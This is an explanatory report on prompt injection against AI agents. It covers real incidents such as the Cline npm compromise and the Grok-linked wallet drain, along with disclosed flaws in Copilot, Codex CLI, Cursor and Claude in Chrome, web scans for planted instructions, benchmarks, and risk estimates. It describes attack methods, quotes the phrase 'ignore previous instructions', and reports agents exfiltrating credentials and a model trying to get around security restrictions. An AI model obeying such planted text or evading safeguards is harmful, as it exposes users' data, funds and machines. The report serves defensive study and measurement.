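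In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) explains how this could lead to a malicious release. The sorting bot could tamper with a cache (stored files that speed up later jobs) that the project's publishing jobs also used. An attacker could use the cache to steal the credentials for publishing Cline's nightly test versions, and these credentials also worked for the production version. The vulnerability existed from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026.

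According to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Cline ignored Khan's last email, sent on 7 February. Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the bot about half an hour later. By then, an account whose name imitated GitHub's automation service had opened and closed a series of test issues.

On 17 February, someone used a compromised token to publish a new version of Cline on npm, a registry from which developers install software packages. Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that the only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, on the developer's machine. The package stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected, because automated systems also download packages.

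OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so this did far less damage than malware sent through the same channel could have. The sorting bot is the most likely source of the token, given the test issues in January, but this is not certain. The AI Incident Database lists one report that calls the cache attack "suspected", and Khan says he tested the flaw only on a copy of the project.

If so, the model failed by obeying the title, but Cline's configuration allowed that failure to lead to a compromised release. The bot read text from anyone, could run any command, and shared a cache with the publishing system. A bot that only labels bug reports needs almost none of this access. Cline removed the bot on 9 February, but the stolen token still worked eight days later. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, Cline afterwards revoked the token and switched to a publishing method that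 doesn't rely on long-lived tokens.

The cryptocurrency theft involved Grok, xAI's chatbot, and a bot run by the company Bankr that transfers cryptocurrency in response to posts on X. Bankr had automatically created a wallet for Grok's X account. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker gave the wallet a digital collectible, which unlocked the wallet's transfer tools. The attacker then posted a message to Grok, apparently in Morse code. Grok translated it in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot, and the bot treated the reply as an order.

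The bot sent 3 billion tokens, which the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values at $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr says about 80% of the money has come back and the rest is in dispute, so the lasting loss may be $30,000 to $40,000. Some details are uncertain because someone deleted the attacker's original message, and CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* relied on other people's descriptions of it.

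Grok did little more than translate a message, which is usually harmless. The expensive mistake was in Bankr's software, which treated anything Grok posted as a decision by the wallet's owner. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, so there may have been no one there who could have refused the transfer.

The small number of well-documented losses is weak evidence that hijackings are rare. Both of these cases left public traces, one in a package registry and the other on a blockchain. A theft from a private inbox would leave none, and the victim might never notice it. A company that does notice may prefer to keep quiet.

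### Flaws in live products

Researchers who find a flaw in a product usually tell the developer before they publish. Their reports show that an attack was possible, but not that anyone used it against a real user.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and files. Aim Security, which discovered it, showed in June 2025 that an attacker only had to send the victim an email. When the victim later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow its hidden instructions and place private data in the web address of an image. The victim's software then loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without the victim clicking anything.

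The attack worked with Copilot's default settings but needed several failures at once. Microsoft's injection detector missed the email, the model followed its instructions, and the rules about which outside addresses Copilot could use had a gap. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said the flaw had affected no customers.

Two flaws in coding agents were in the software meant to limit the damage after an attacker has fooled the model. In OpenAI's Codex CLI (CVE-2025-59532), the sandbox was on, but it used the model's own output to decide which folder the agent could write to, so its protection depended on the model's judgement. A hijacked agent could therefore change files outside the user's project, although the sandbox still blocked network access. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.39.0.

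The flaw in Cursor (CVE-2026-22708) affected users who let the agent run commands from an approved list without asking. Some commands built into the shell bypassed this check. An attacker who had hijacked the agent could use them to change settings that approved commands relied on, making a trusted command do something harmful. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3.

The browser extension Claude in Chrome, often called Claude for Chrome, had three disclosed flaws in 2026. Koi, a security company, found that any website could send instructions to the extension as if the user had typed them. The extension accepted messages from every address ending in claude.ai, and one of those addresses hosted a CAPTCHA (a test that a visitor is human) with a bug that let outsiders run code there. The extension had more than three million users. Anthropic fixed the problem.

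In late April, LayerX disclosed ClaudeBleed, a flaw in Claude in Chrome. The extension trusted any code running inside the claude.ai page, including code from other extensions. LayerX showed that an extension with no special permissions could use this to bypass the user's confirmation and act in Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. In May, Anthropic limited outside requests to nine fixed tasks, so other extensions could no longer write their own instructions.

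Manifold Security then found that another extension could still start those nine tasks by faking a click, because Claude in Chrome didn't check whether a click came from a person. The Hacker News (2026) inspected Claude in Chrome's code and confirmed the flaw. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 under the default settings and 9.6 in the optional "Act without asking" mode. By default, the extension asks for approval before it reads anything, but this protection relies on the user noticing that they never asked for the task. In "Act without asking" mode, the task runs without a prompt.

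The attack also requires the victim to have installed a malicious extension that can run code on claude.ai. It would add little if the extension could already read Gmail pages directly. Even after starting a task that reads mail, the attacker still has to get the result out.

Judging by what is public, Anthropic has been slow to fix the flaw, although the fix Manifold proposed is one line long. Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day but closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix." The version it released on 7 July contained the same code, and by 14 July Anthropic had not released a patch or responded publicly.

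The forged-click attack worked with Opus, Sonnet and Fable models. This was not a failure of the models, because the instruction arrived through a channel that belongs to the user. Even a model that ignored every instruction on web pages would have followed it.

Manifold's demonstration was one of four that different teams published within about ten days in July. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the same flaw underlies all four. In each, an agent with access to private accounts acts for the wrong party, but the attacks need different fixes. One of the other demonstrations poisoned an agent's memory, and checking for real clicks would not prevent that.

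### Instructions planted on the web

Flaw reports come from researchers looking for weaknesses. To find out what attackers are actually trying, Google searched the public web for planted instructions, using Common Crawl, an archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages each month.

Most pages that contain a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" are articles about prompt injection, so Google filtered the pages in three stages:

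1. A program selected pages with common injection phrases.
2. Gemini judged what each suspicious text was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page.
3. People reviewed the results.

Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted assistants to add useful context to summaries, and others wanted them to recommend the owner's business. Some owners tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading.

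Most of the malicious instructions Google found on websites seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. A small number were meant to steal data, and several sites carried commands to delete the files on a user's machine. Google considered the deletion command it published unlikely to work. It found no significant number of advanced attacks, even though researchers had published effective methods in 2025.

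Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no count, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. Three months is also a short period for inferring a trend.

The attacks Google found were unsophisticated partly because of how it searched. The first filter looks for well-known phrases, which a skilled attacker would avoid. Many of the texts that got past detectors in Nasr and colleagues' tests looked like routine office policy, and this filter would probably have missed them. Google acknowledges that its method can miss unusual wording. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, so the scan could not have found the message to Grok or an injection in an email. The scan shows that crude attacks were common on the open web, but gives little evidence of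 how many careful ones there were.

The security company Forcepoint searched live websites for similar phrases. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten of the prompt injections the company found. One was meant to make agents send $5,000 through PayPal, and another to direct them to a donation link. Others were meant to obtain a secret key, delete files or send visitors to a particular site.

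Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using injection as a weapon, but some of the ten injections look like jokes. One told the assistant to write a poem about corn, and another told it to keep inserting the word "cows". A third was labelled "AI funnies" in the page's code, which Sewani interprets as camouflage. Sewani also thinks similar texts on several sites point to organised tools, but people copying a joke from one another would leave the same pattern. Sewani names no victim for any of them, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

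SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes two later cases, found by the security company Zscaler, that showed clearer criminal intent. One website pretended to offer a Python software library and used hidden keywords to rank higher in search results. Human visitors saw a demand to pay for a "developer key". Hidden text contained instructions for AI agents to pay the fee in cryptocurrency, along with code for the transfer. The fee was 0.0012 ether, a few dollars. Zscaler suspects the attacker kept it small to stay below agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. Zscaler traced the attacker to ten code repositories with links to similar sites.

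Zscaler built a test agent with a browser and a payment tool and ran it with 26 models. Four of them paid, all older models: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also done badly in Gray Swan's competition. The attacker's real wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount on the website, so there is no sign that the attack made money from agents.

*Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, reports web injections in real use. In one example, highlighted by the security company Proofpoint, a scam page contained hidden instructions to AI systems that review advertisements. The instructions were meant to get the scam approved and shown to people, so the eventual victims of such an attack needn't use an AI agent themselves.

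### Tools for sale

Criminals have also begun to sell prompt injection tools. Proofpoint found several on underground forums and calls them experimental but no longer hypothetical. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports subscriptions from about $150 a month. The advertisements don't prove that the tools work, since sellers have a reason to exaggerate. If the tools do work, buyers won't need the skill that Google found lacking on the open web.

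Bitsight, which monitors criminal activity online, followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67% over that period, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). The figure doesn't separate injection from the other two subjects, and much of the discussion is about using agents to attack other systems. One seller, for instance, offers a hacking agent that runs on stolen API keys, so the keys' owners pay for the attacks. Jailbreaking was still the most discussed AI topic on the forums.

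The evidence is stronger that criminals are targeting the add-ons people install for their agents. A campaign called FakeGit used about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub repositories to spread malware. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or as skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. The criminals wanted public registries of AI tools to list these fakes. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the number of skills the security company ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000 in the first half of 2026.

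Some of the rise may come from growth in the total number of skills or from better detection by ESET. It is also unclear how many of these skills manipulate a model. Many may run ordinary malware once installed, in which case the attack deceives the person who installs the skill, and the model's resistance to injection is irrelevant.

### A challenge that nobody won

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an OpenClaw assistant an email address and invited the public to try to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. The assistant, Fiu, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Its only special protection was a prompt of about 15 lines, with instructions never to reveal the file or run commands from emails. Fiu could send email, but the prompt required its owner's approval first. The prize eventually reached $1,000, according to the challenge's website, hackmyclaw (2026).

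*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in the first three days. Senders posed as administrators, invented emergencies and compliance audits, and wrote in several languages. By June, when Willison (2026) discussed the results, about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts, and nobody had obtained the secret.

Willison found this surprising and took it as a sign that developers' training against injection is working. He still advises against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a better attacker might succeed where 6,000 attempts had failed.

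None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, but they weren't independent, since one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Counting each of the 2,000 people as a single trial puts the success rate below 0.15% per person with 95% confidence. If the attempts had been independent, the limit would be 0.05% per attempt. Both limits apply only to attackers like those who took part, under the same conditions.

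Those conditions favoured the defender. Fiu didn't answer unsuccessful emails, so attackers had no responses to learn from. It also read its mail only every few hours. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 messages with the agent would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once.

Fiu also had unusually good reason to be suspicious, because nearly all of its mail was hostile. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. After a few hundred attacks it started to skip messages that looked like injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. An assistant with a normal inbox would receive very few attacks among its genuine mail and couldn't skip messages so freely. The challenge also didn't measure whether Fiu could still do useful work.

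The single goal also made the defence easier, because the prompt named the file that attackers wanted. A real user can't list everything an attacker might want from an inbox. An email that made Fiu mislead its owner would not have counted as a successful attack.

veganmosfet (2026), in *BrokenClaw Part 7*, reports the opposite result with OpenClaw and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. When the user asked for a summary of an email, the agent reliably ran code that gave the attacker remote control of the machine, although the attack needed "a few tricks". This was the seventh part of a series that had also covered GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. It comes from one researcher's own installation, so it doesn't give a success rate for other users.

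The two results are compatible because someone who runs OpenClaw on their own computer can see how the agent handles each email and revise the text, which people in the challenge could not do.

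## How do laboratory rates relate to risk in deployment?

A laboratory success rate is the share of attacks that work once the attacker's text has reached the agent. The harm in real use also depends on how often agents encounter such texts, what a hijacked agent can do, and how its user has set it up. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates from their competition as a measure of a model's security in deployment. Real conditions can make the risk lower or higher than one would expect from a test result.

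### Why the risk may be lower

Participants in the competition saw the conversation in advance and knew which tool call they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to find out or guess this information. Developers' own automated attackers can have even more information. The one OpenAI trained for its Atlas browser could read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't disclose to outside users.

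Tests also let attackers try many times without consequences. Shade could attack each scenario 200 times, but someone who sent 200 strange emails to one person would probably attract attention and might never learn why the attacks had failed.

An attacker can rehearse before targeting a victim by opening an account with the same product, trying texts on their own copy of the agent, and sending the victim only the best one. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* describes automated monitors that can catch people testing attacks on the company's platform. An attacker can avoid these monitors by practising on an open-weight model they run themselves, though attacks developed on weak models rarely work on strong ones. Even an attacker who practises on the same product has to guess what the victim's agent has stored in memory and which accounts it can access.

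### Why the risk may be higher

The competition allowed the agent only one turn, which ruled out attacks that build up over several exchanges. OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas found injections that steered the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. Most earlier automated methods had produced only simple failures, such as one unwanted tool call. Tests that use a fixed set of attacks also miss attacks invented later.

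Some runs count as resistance even though the agent never encountered the attack. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), a study of small, older models, distinguishes these runs from actual resistance. In one condition, Claude Haiku followed the planted text in none of 20 runs, but in nine of them it called no tools and so never read the text. Based on the other 11 runs, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate per encounter is about 24%. It would have been about 14% if the agent had read the text and resisted in all 20.

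Detector scores can be too good for a similar reason. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets each detector's threshold to flag 1% of a set of harmless texts, then reports the result on those same texts. The paper notes that this favours the detectors, since a company must choose the threshold before knowing what its agents will read.

An attacker may also be able to bypass the model. Some developers connect their coding agents to a model through a third-party router, a service that relays requests and answers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) tested what happens if the router alters the model's answer before passing it on. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, all in commonly used high-permission modes, failed to block any of the altered tool calls. The model's training couldn't help, because the router made the changes after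 the model had answered.

*How we contain Claude across products* describes similar failures in Anthropic's own software. Three vulnerabilities in Claude Code let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code started up and ran an attacker's command from a settings file in the project folder before asking whether the user trusted that folder.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine instructions, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. One step was to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs. A test of indirect injection would never include this attack, because the instruction came from the user and the model's defences compare actions with what the user asked for.

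The two kinds of error apply to different attackers, so they don't cancel out. Laboratory rates probably overstate the danger from someone who knows little about the victim and plants text in the hope that an agent will read it. They are more likely to understate the danger from someone who chooses a target, studies its software and has time to rehearse.

### From a success rate to a number of incidents

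A simple model shows what else has to be known:

harmful events = tasks × share of tasks that meet an injection × success per encounter × share of hijacked agents with the powers the attack needs

Suppose a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and one task in 100,000 exposes an agent to a prompt injection. These assumed numbers give 100 encounters a day. At 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.5's hijack rate in the competition, an agent is hijacked every two days on average. At 0.08%, the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own browser test with safeguards on, a hijack occurs about every 12 days. If one hijacked agent in ten has the powers the attack requires, harm occurs every 20 days at the first rate and about every four months at the second.

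The next table varies the assumed encounter rate and gives the number of hijacks a year, before the last factor.

| Tasks that meet an injection | Encounters a day | Hijacks a year at 0.5% | Hijacks a year at 0.08% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,825 | 292 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 183 | 29 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

Using the stronger result instead of the weaker one cuts the number of hijacks by a factor of about six. Moving from the top row to the bottom row cuts it by a factor of 1,000, and both rows are hard to rule out. The share of tasks that encounter an injection is therefore the most uncertain term.

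Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) come closest to a measurement in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000, and found another 2,046 pages through two search engines for internet-connected machines.

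Most of these texts would do little harm. The most common type is an instruction to output nonsense, and many others forbid AI systems to copy the page or are meant to expose automated visitors. At most 151 of the 11,722 pages contained instructions meant to extract confidential information or run damaging commands. Even if all 151 came from Common Crawl, that would be about one page in 8 million.

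If an agent read 20 randomly chosen pages per task, it would encounter an injection in about one in 6,200 tasks, and one of the more dangerous kinds in at most about one in 400,000. The assumed rate of one in 100,000 lies between these two. But agents don't read pages at random, and attackers will put their texts where agents are likely to go. At least 5,400 of the injections in Common Crawl were in HTTP headers, which are technical lines sent with a page. An agent that reads only the page's text never sees them. The search also missed injections with unusual wording and couldn't cover private email, which a careful attacker might prefer. The true rate for agent tasks could be many times higher or lower.

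Khodayari and colleagues also tested injections from the web in 5,200 trials, in which 13 models had to summarise pages. The models followed the injections in up to 8% of trials, with the highest rates for smaller models that received plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The injections came from real websites, so this test is closer to ordinary use than the competition was. However, a summary gives an attacker little to misuse, so the test provides no evidence about the last factor.

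The last factor has to describe the agents that attackers actually hijack, not the average agent. An attacker who wants money will look for agents that can make payments. Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers* reports that Rami McCarthy of the security company Wiz describes browser agents as combining moderate autonomy with very high access. Access is also growing. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of Anthropic's internal services, and that such access is now routine. The expected damage could therefore stay the same or grow even as a model becomes harder to hijack.

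### Mass attacks and a single target

The average success rate is most useful for estimating the effect of mass attacks, in which the attacker doesn't care which agents are hijacked. If an attacker's text reaches 10,000 agents and works on 0.5% of them, it hijacks about 50. Halving the rate halves that number.

A competition's success rate is an average over many attack texts, including bad ones, and many targets. A mass attacker would send the text with the highest average success rate across targets. An attacker who wants one company's files looks for the text most likely to work on that company's agent, and the competition's average is almost no help in estimating how likely that text is to succeed.

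Opus 4.5 had the lowest average attack success rate in the competition, yet participants found a working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half of the time. In those 13 scenarios, an attacker who already had a working attack would have had roughly an even chance of success on a single attempt, about 100 times the average rate.

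The same thing has happened in a live product. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. In testing, it succeeded 50% of the time when the user asked for thorough research on the day's emails about hiring a new employee. An attacker would have needed the user to make that kind of request, but employees do ask about hiring.

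A filter that catches 99% of attacks could prevent nearly all of the hijacks in a mass attack, so Willison goes too far in calling such a filter effectively worthless. His reason is that an attacker will search for the few attacks that still work. This applies better to a valuable target, although the attacker still has to find the working text. Anthropic reports that on one Gray Swan benchmark about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, rising to 5 or 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, so even persistent attackers usually failed. Better resistance can therefore make a targeted attack harder even if some working text always exists.

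### How people set up their agents

Developers' tests with safeguards assume that users leave the safeguards on. According to figures published by Anthropic, about half of active Claude Code terminal users had, by mid-2026, written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Nearly all of those users had written a very broad rule. Of all active users, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In total, 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

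Auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it runs, so its adoption should undo some of this. Users who go back to manual approval get their old rules back, and they may also miss most dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the testers caught a dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

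*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found similar behavior among users of other agents. It surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands, and 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. More developers (36%) did this for use of the internet, outside services or connected tools than for any other kind of action, and this kind also carries the most injection risk. Even among developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

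Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents weren't more careful either. Of this group, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

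In the survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards than other developers. The most autonomous agents may therefore also be the easiest to hijack. If so, a risk model that multiplies two overall averages would underestimate the harm.

Wu and colleagues' survey sample is not representative. They recruited through social media and a paid research platform, kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing careless and suspicious ones, and relied on self-reported habits. The exact percentages may not hold for other developers, and the survey didn't cover office workers who use an agent for email.

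Weaker settings matter much more for some models than for others. Trajectory Labs, whose test of Claude Code's auto mode had no successful attacks, also ran its 720 attempts per model with protections reduced. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 5.83% of the time in Codex's Auto-review mode and 19.03% in its Full Access mode. For three Claude models with permission checks bypassed, the average success rate was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Anthropic paid for the test, and the attacks were developed against an older Claude model. The test also left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

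OpenAI has not published the share of Codex sessions that run in Full Access mode. If it were a quarter, as Anthropic found for the equivalent mode in Claude Code, the average rate for Sol would be 9.1% instead of 5.83%, and more than half of the hijacks would come from those sessions.

### What field data exist

A good check on laboratory rates would run the same attacks on the same agent in a test and in its live product. Two cases come close. OpenAI's GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending machine before it manipulated the real one. According to VentureBeat, PromptArmor found an attack on Claude Cowork that worked with both Opus 4.5 and the smaller Haiku model. Cowork blocked most outside destinations but had to allow Anthropic's own servers, so the hijacked agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account on those servers. Neither case gives a success rate comparable to a laboratory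 figure, but the Cowork attack shows how an agent can leak data even when its model has a very low average attack success rate and its sandbox works.

Developers are in the best position to measure how often agents encounter prompt injections, because their detectors inspect what agents read. OpenAI says it watches for attacks across its products and has several automated monitors for prompt injection. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how often its agents encounter injections or how many succeed. When OpenAI updated Atlas in December 2025, a spokesperson declined to tell reporters whether the changes had measurably reduced successful attacks.

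Anthropic publishes field data on related problems. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that during internal use, the model tried to get around security restrictions or gain improper access in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, the company also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't cover sessions that weren't flagged, and the gap between modes may partly reflect people choosing different modes for different work. They also concern harmful actions in general, so they don't measure how many sessions involved an attacker.

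Similar figures for injections would leave out any that detectors missed, but they would still give a lower limit for the encounter rate, which is currently little more than a guess.

### What do rare incidents show?

Few attacks on deployed agents have led to confirmed losses. This could mean that current protection is already good enough for many uses. Willison (2026) takes the failure of 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email assistant as a sign that training now makes injection much harder. The OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, found no reports of specific harm from injections in Atlas.

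Under the risk model, the number of incidents depends on both how well an agent resists attacks and how many it faces, so a low count could reflect a strong defence or a lack of attackers. For example, an agent that resists 99.5% of attacks and faces 100 a day is hijacked once every two days on average, as often as an agent that resists half of all attacks and faces one a day.

Google thinks attackers have had little reason to try prompt injection because it used to be difficult and unreliable. Even a hijacked system often couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions. Google expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers use their own agents to automate the work. Its web scans found that malicious injections rose 32% in three months. If that rate continued, their number would triple in a year, enough to cancel a threefold improvement in resistance.

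Others answer that many hijacks go unseen. Anthropic explains that once an injection has made an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Isolation can make hijacks even harder to detect. When companies asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork, the reason was that the virtual machine containing the agent also kept the software out. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did. If 1% of hijacks became public, we would know of about two of the 183 a year in the middle row of the table.

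Some harms are more likely than others to go unnoticed. People usually notice missing money or deleted files, so the small number of reports of these losses is fairly good evidence that mass attacks of this kind are not yet succeeding widely. Stealing data leaves the original in place, and a misleading summary can look like an accurate one. For these harms, a lack of reports is only weak evidence that attacks are not succeeding, especially when the attacker has chosen a single victim.

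## What tests would measure robustness properly?

A test stops being useful once every strong model passes it. Most public tests of prompt injection have reached that point, and developers have begun to retire them. Models that pass them can still fail against a new attacker, so a sound test needs fresh attacks and a precise description of the system being attacked.

### Why benchmarks wear out

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of email, banking and travel tasks, is the most popular test. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the attacker's text goes where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. A program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether, for example, money has moved. *SecOPD* (2026) used a version with 949 pairings of a user task and an attacker's goal.

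AgentDojo's environments remain more useful than its attacks. In those environments, Yin and colleagues' trained attacker usually succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, while the standard attack never did. An attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo is therefore little evidence of robustness unless the tester wrote new attacks.

InjecAgent has 1,054 cases built from 17 tools that the user needs and 62 that the attacker wants to trigger. Each case involves a single simulated tool call, while a real agent may read hundreds of tool results in one task. The test was therefore narrow even before its attack templates stopped working on models.

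WASP tests browser agents in Reddit and GitLab environments, with 84 combinations of user task, attacker's goal and form of injection, according to *Heads of Security* (2026). The benchmark records only whether an attack succeeded, which can hide a weakness. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), agents partly followed the attacker in up to 86% of cases, and WASP's creators described much of the apparent protection as "security by incompetence". An agent that fails to finish an attack because it browses badly may become less safe as its browsing improves. Kurakin and colleagues write that frontier models have saturated all three benchmarks since autumn 2025.

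Anthropic used the Agent Red Teaming benchmark (ART), from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, to test agents that call tools. Within 100 attempts, attacks succeeded 63% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 92% of the time against competitors, probably on this benchmark. Later Claude models scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so Anthropic retired ART because it no longer distinguished one model from the next. Its replacement, also from Gray Swan, adds graphical interfaces and shows differences between models after fewer attempts.

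OpenAI's "Connectors" test used known attacks on apps connected to the model. Its "Search and Function-Calling" test covered text that reaches the model through web searches and function calls. OpenAI dropped both when it released GPT-6 Astra because recent models had saturated them. One of the newer tests is already saturated too, since Astra resists 99.99% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

Ranking the most robust models takes a very large test when attacks on them rarely succeed. Suppose attacks succeed 0.5% of the time against one model and 0.2% against another. A tester would need about 6,000 independent attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

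Old tests can still show when a new model is worse than its predecessor. On "Connectors", GPT-5.4 scored 0.998 and its successor GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, according to VentureBeat, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks on new models to check for such declines. Retired injection tests would be worth keeping for the same reason, as long as nobody presents a pass as evidence that the model resists new attacks.

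### The product and its settings

A sound test covers both the whole product and the bare model, and lists the settings used for each. A company that builds on the API needs the bare model's results because, as VentureBeat points out, it doesn't get the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

How much a safeguard helps also depends on the model. OpenAI tested its agents on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without its policy on asking for the user's approval. The policy cut harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. These tasks measured the agents' own mistakes, not attacks, but comparing each model with and without the safeguard would also work for an injection test.

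Even the system prompt can change a test's result. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default prompt in a set of AgentDojo trials. In the transcripts, the agent had often put off financial actions because the request left out details. The researchers switched to a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act, which made this accidental protection less common. Both SecOPD and *SecPO* (2026) ran AgentDojo with a setting that repeats the user's request to the model. This is itself a mild defence, so a laboratory that left it out could measure a higher attack success rate for the same model.

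### The attacker and its budget

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive". A defence-adaptive attacker knows which safeguards are in place and designs attacks around them. An iterative-adaptive attacker revises its text after seeing how the target responds. A test should use an attacker that does both.

*PIPETTE* assumes in its threat model that the attacker knows about the defence, but its experiments used automated attackers with their ordinary public prompts, which contained no instructions about PIPETTE. These attacks succeeded against the trained agents in at most 10% of cases, and an attacker designed to defeat PIPETTE might succeed more often.

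A test should define what counts as one attempt in the attacker's budget. Kurakin and colleagues' study counts a single turn by the model, immediately after it reads the planted text, while SecPO counts a complete job, which can include several turns and tool calls. An attacker with 150 complete jobs learns much more about the target than one with 150 single turns.

An attacker's strength depends on the search method as well as the number of attempts. He et al. ran two search programs on the same 40 AgentDojo cases, with almost the same number of attempts (250 and 248) and the same small model writing the attacks. Against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the program that discards unpromising drafts early succeeded in 50% of cases, while the one that keeps a varied population of drafts succeeded in 92.5%. Testers should therefore report the search method, the attacking model and the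 number of attempts.

### Scenarios and goals

The test scenarios have to be new to the defender. AgentDojo's are public, so the defender may have already seen them. Anthropic kept its browser environments out of training, but only Anthropic can check this. The scenarios should also be representative of the agent's work. He et al. chose their 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded in them against an unprotected model, so the cases make a good stress test but give a poor estimate of how often attacks succeed in general.

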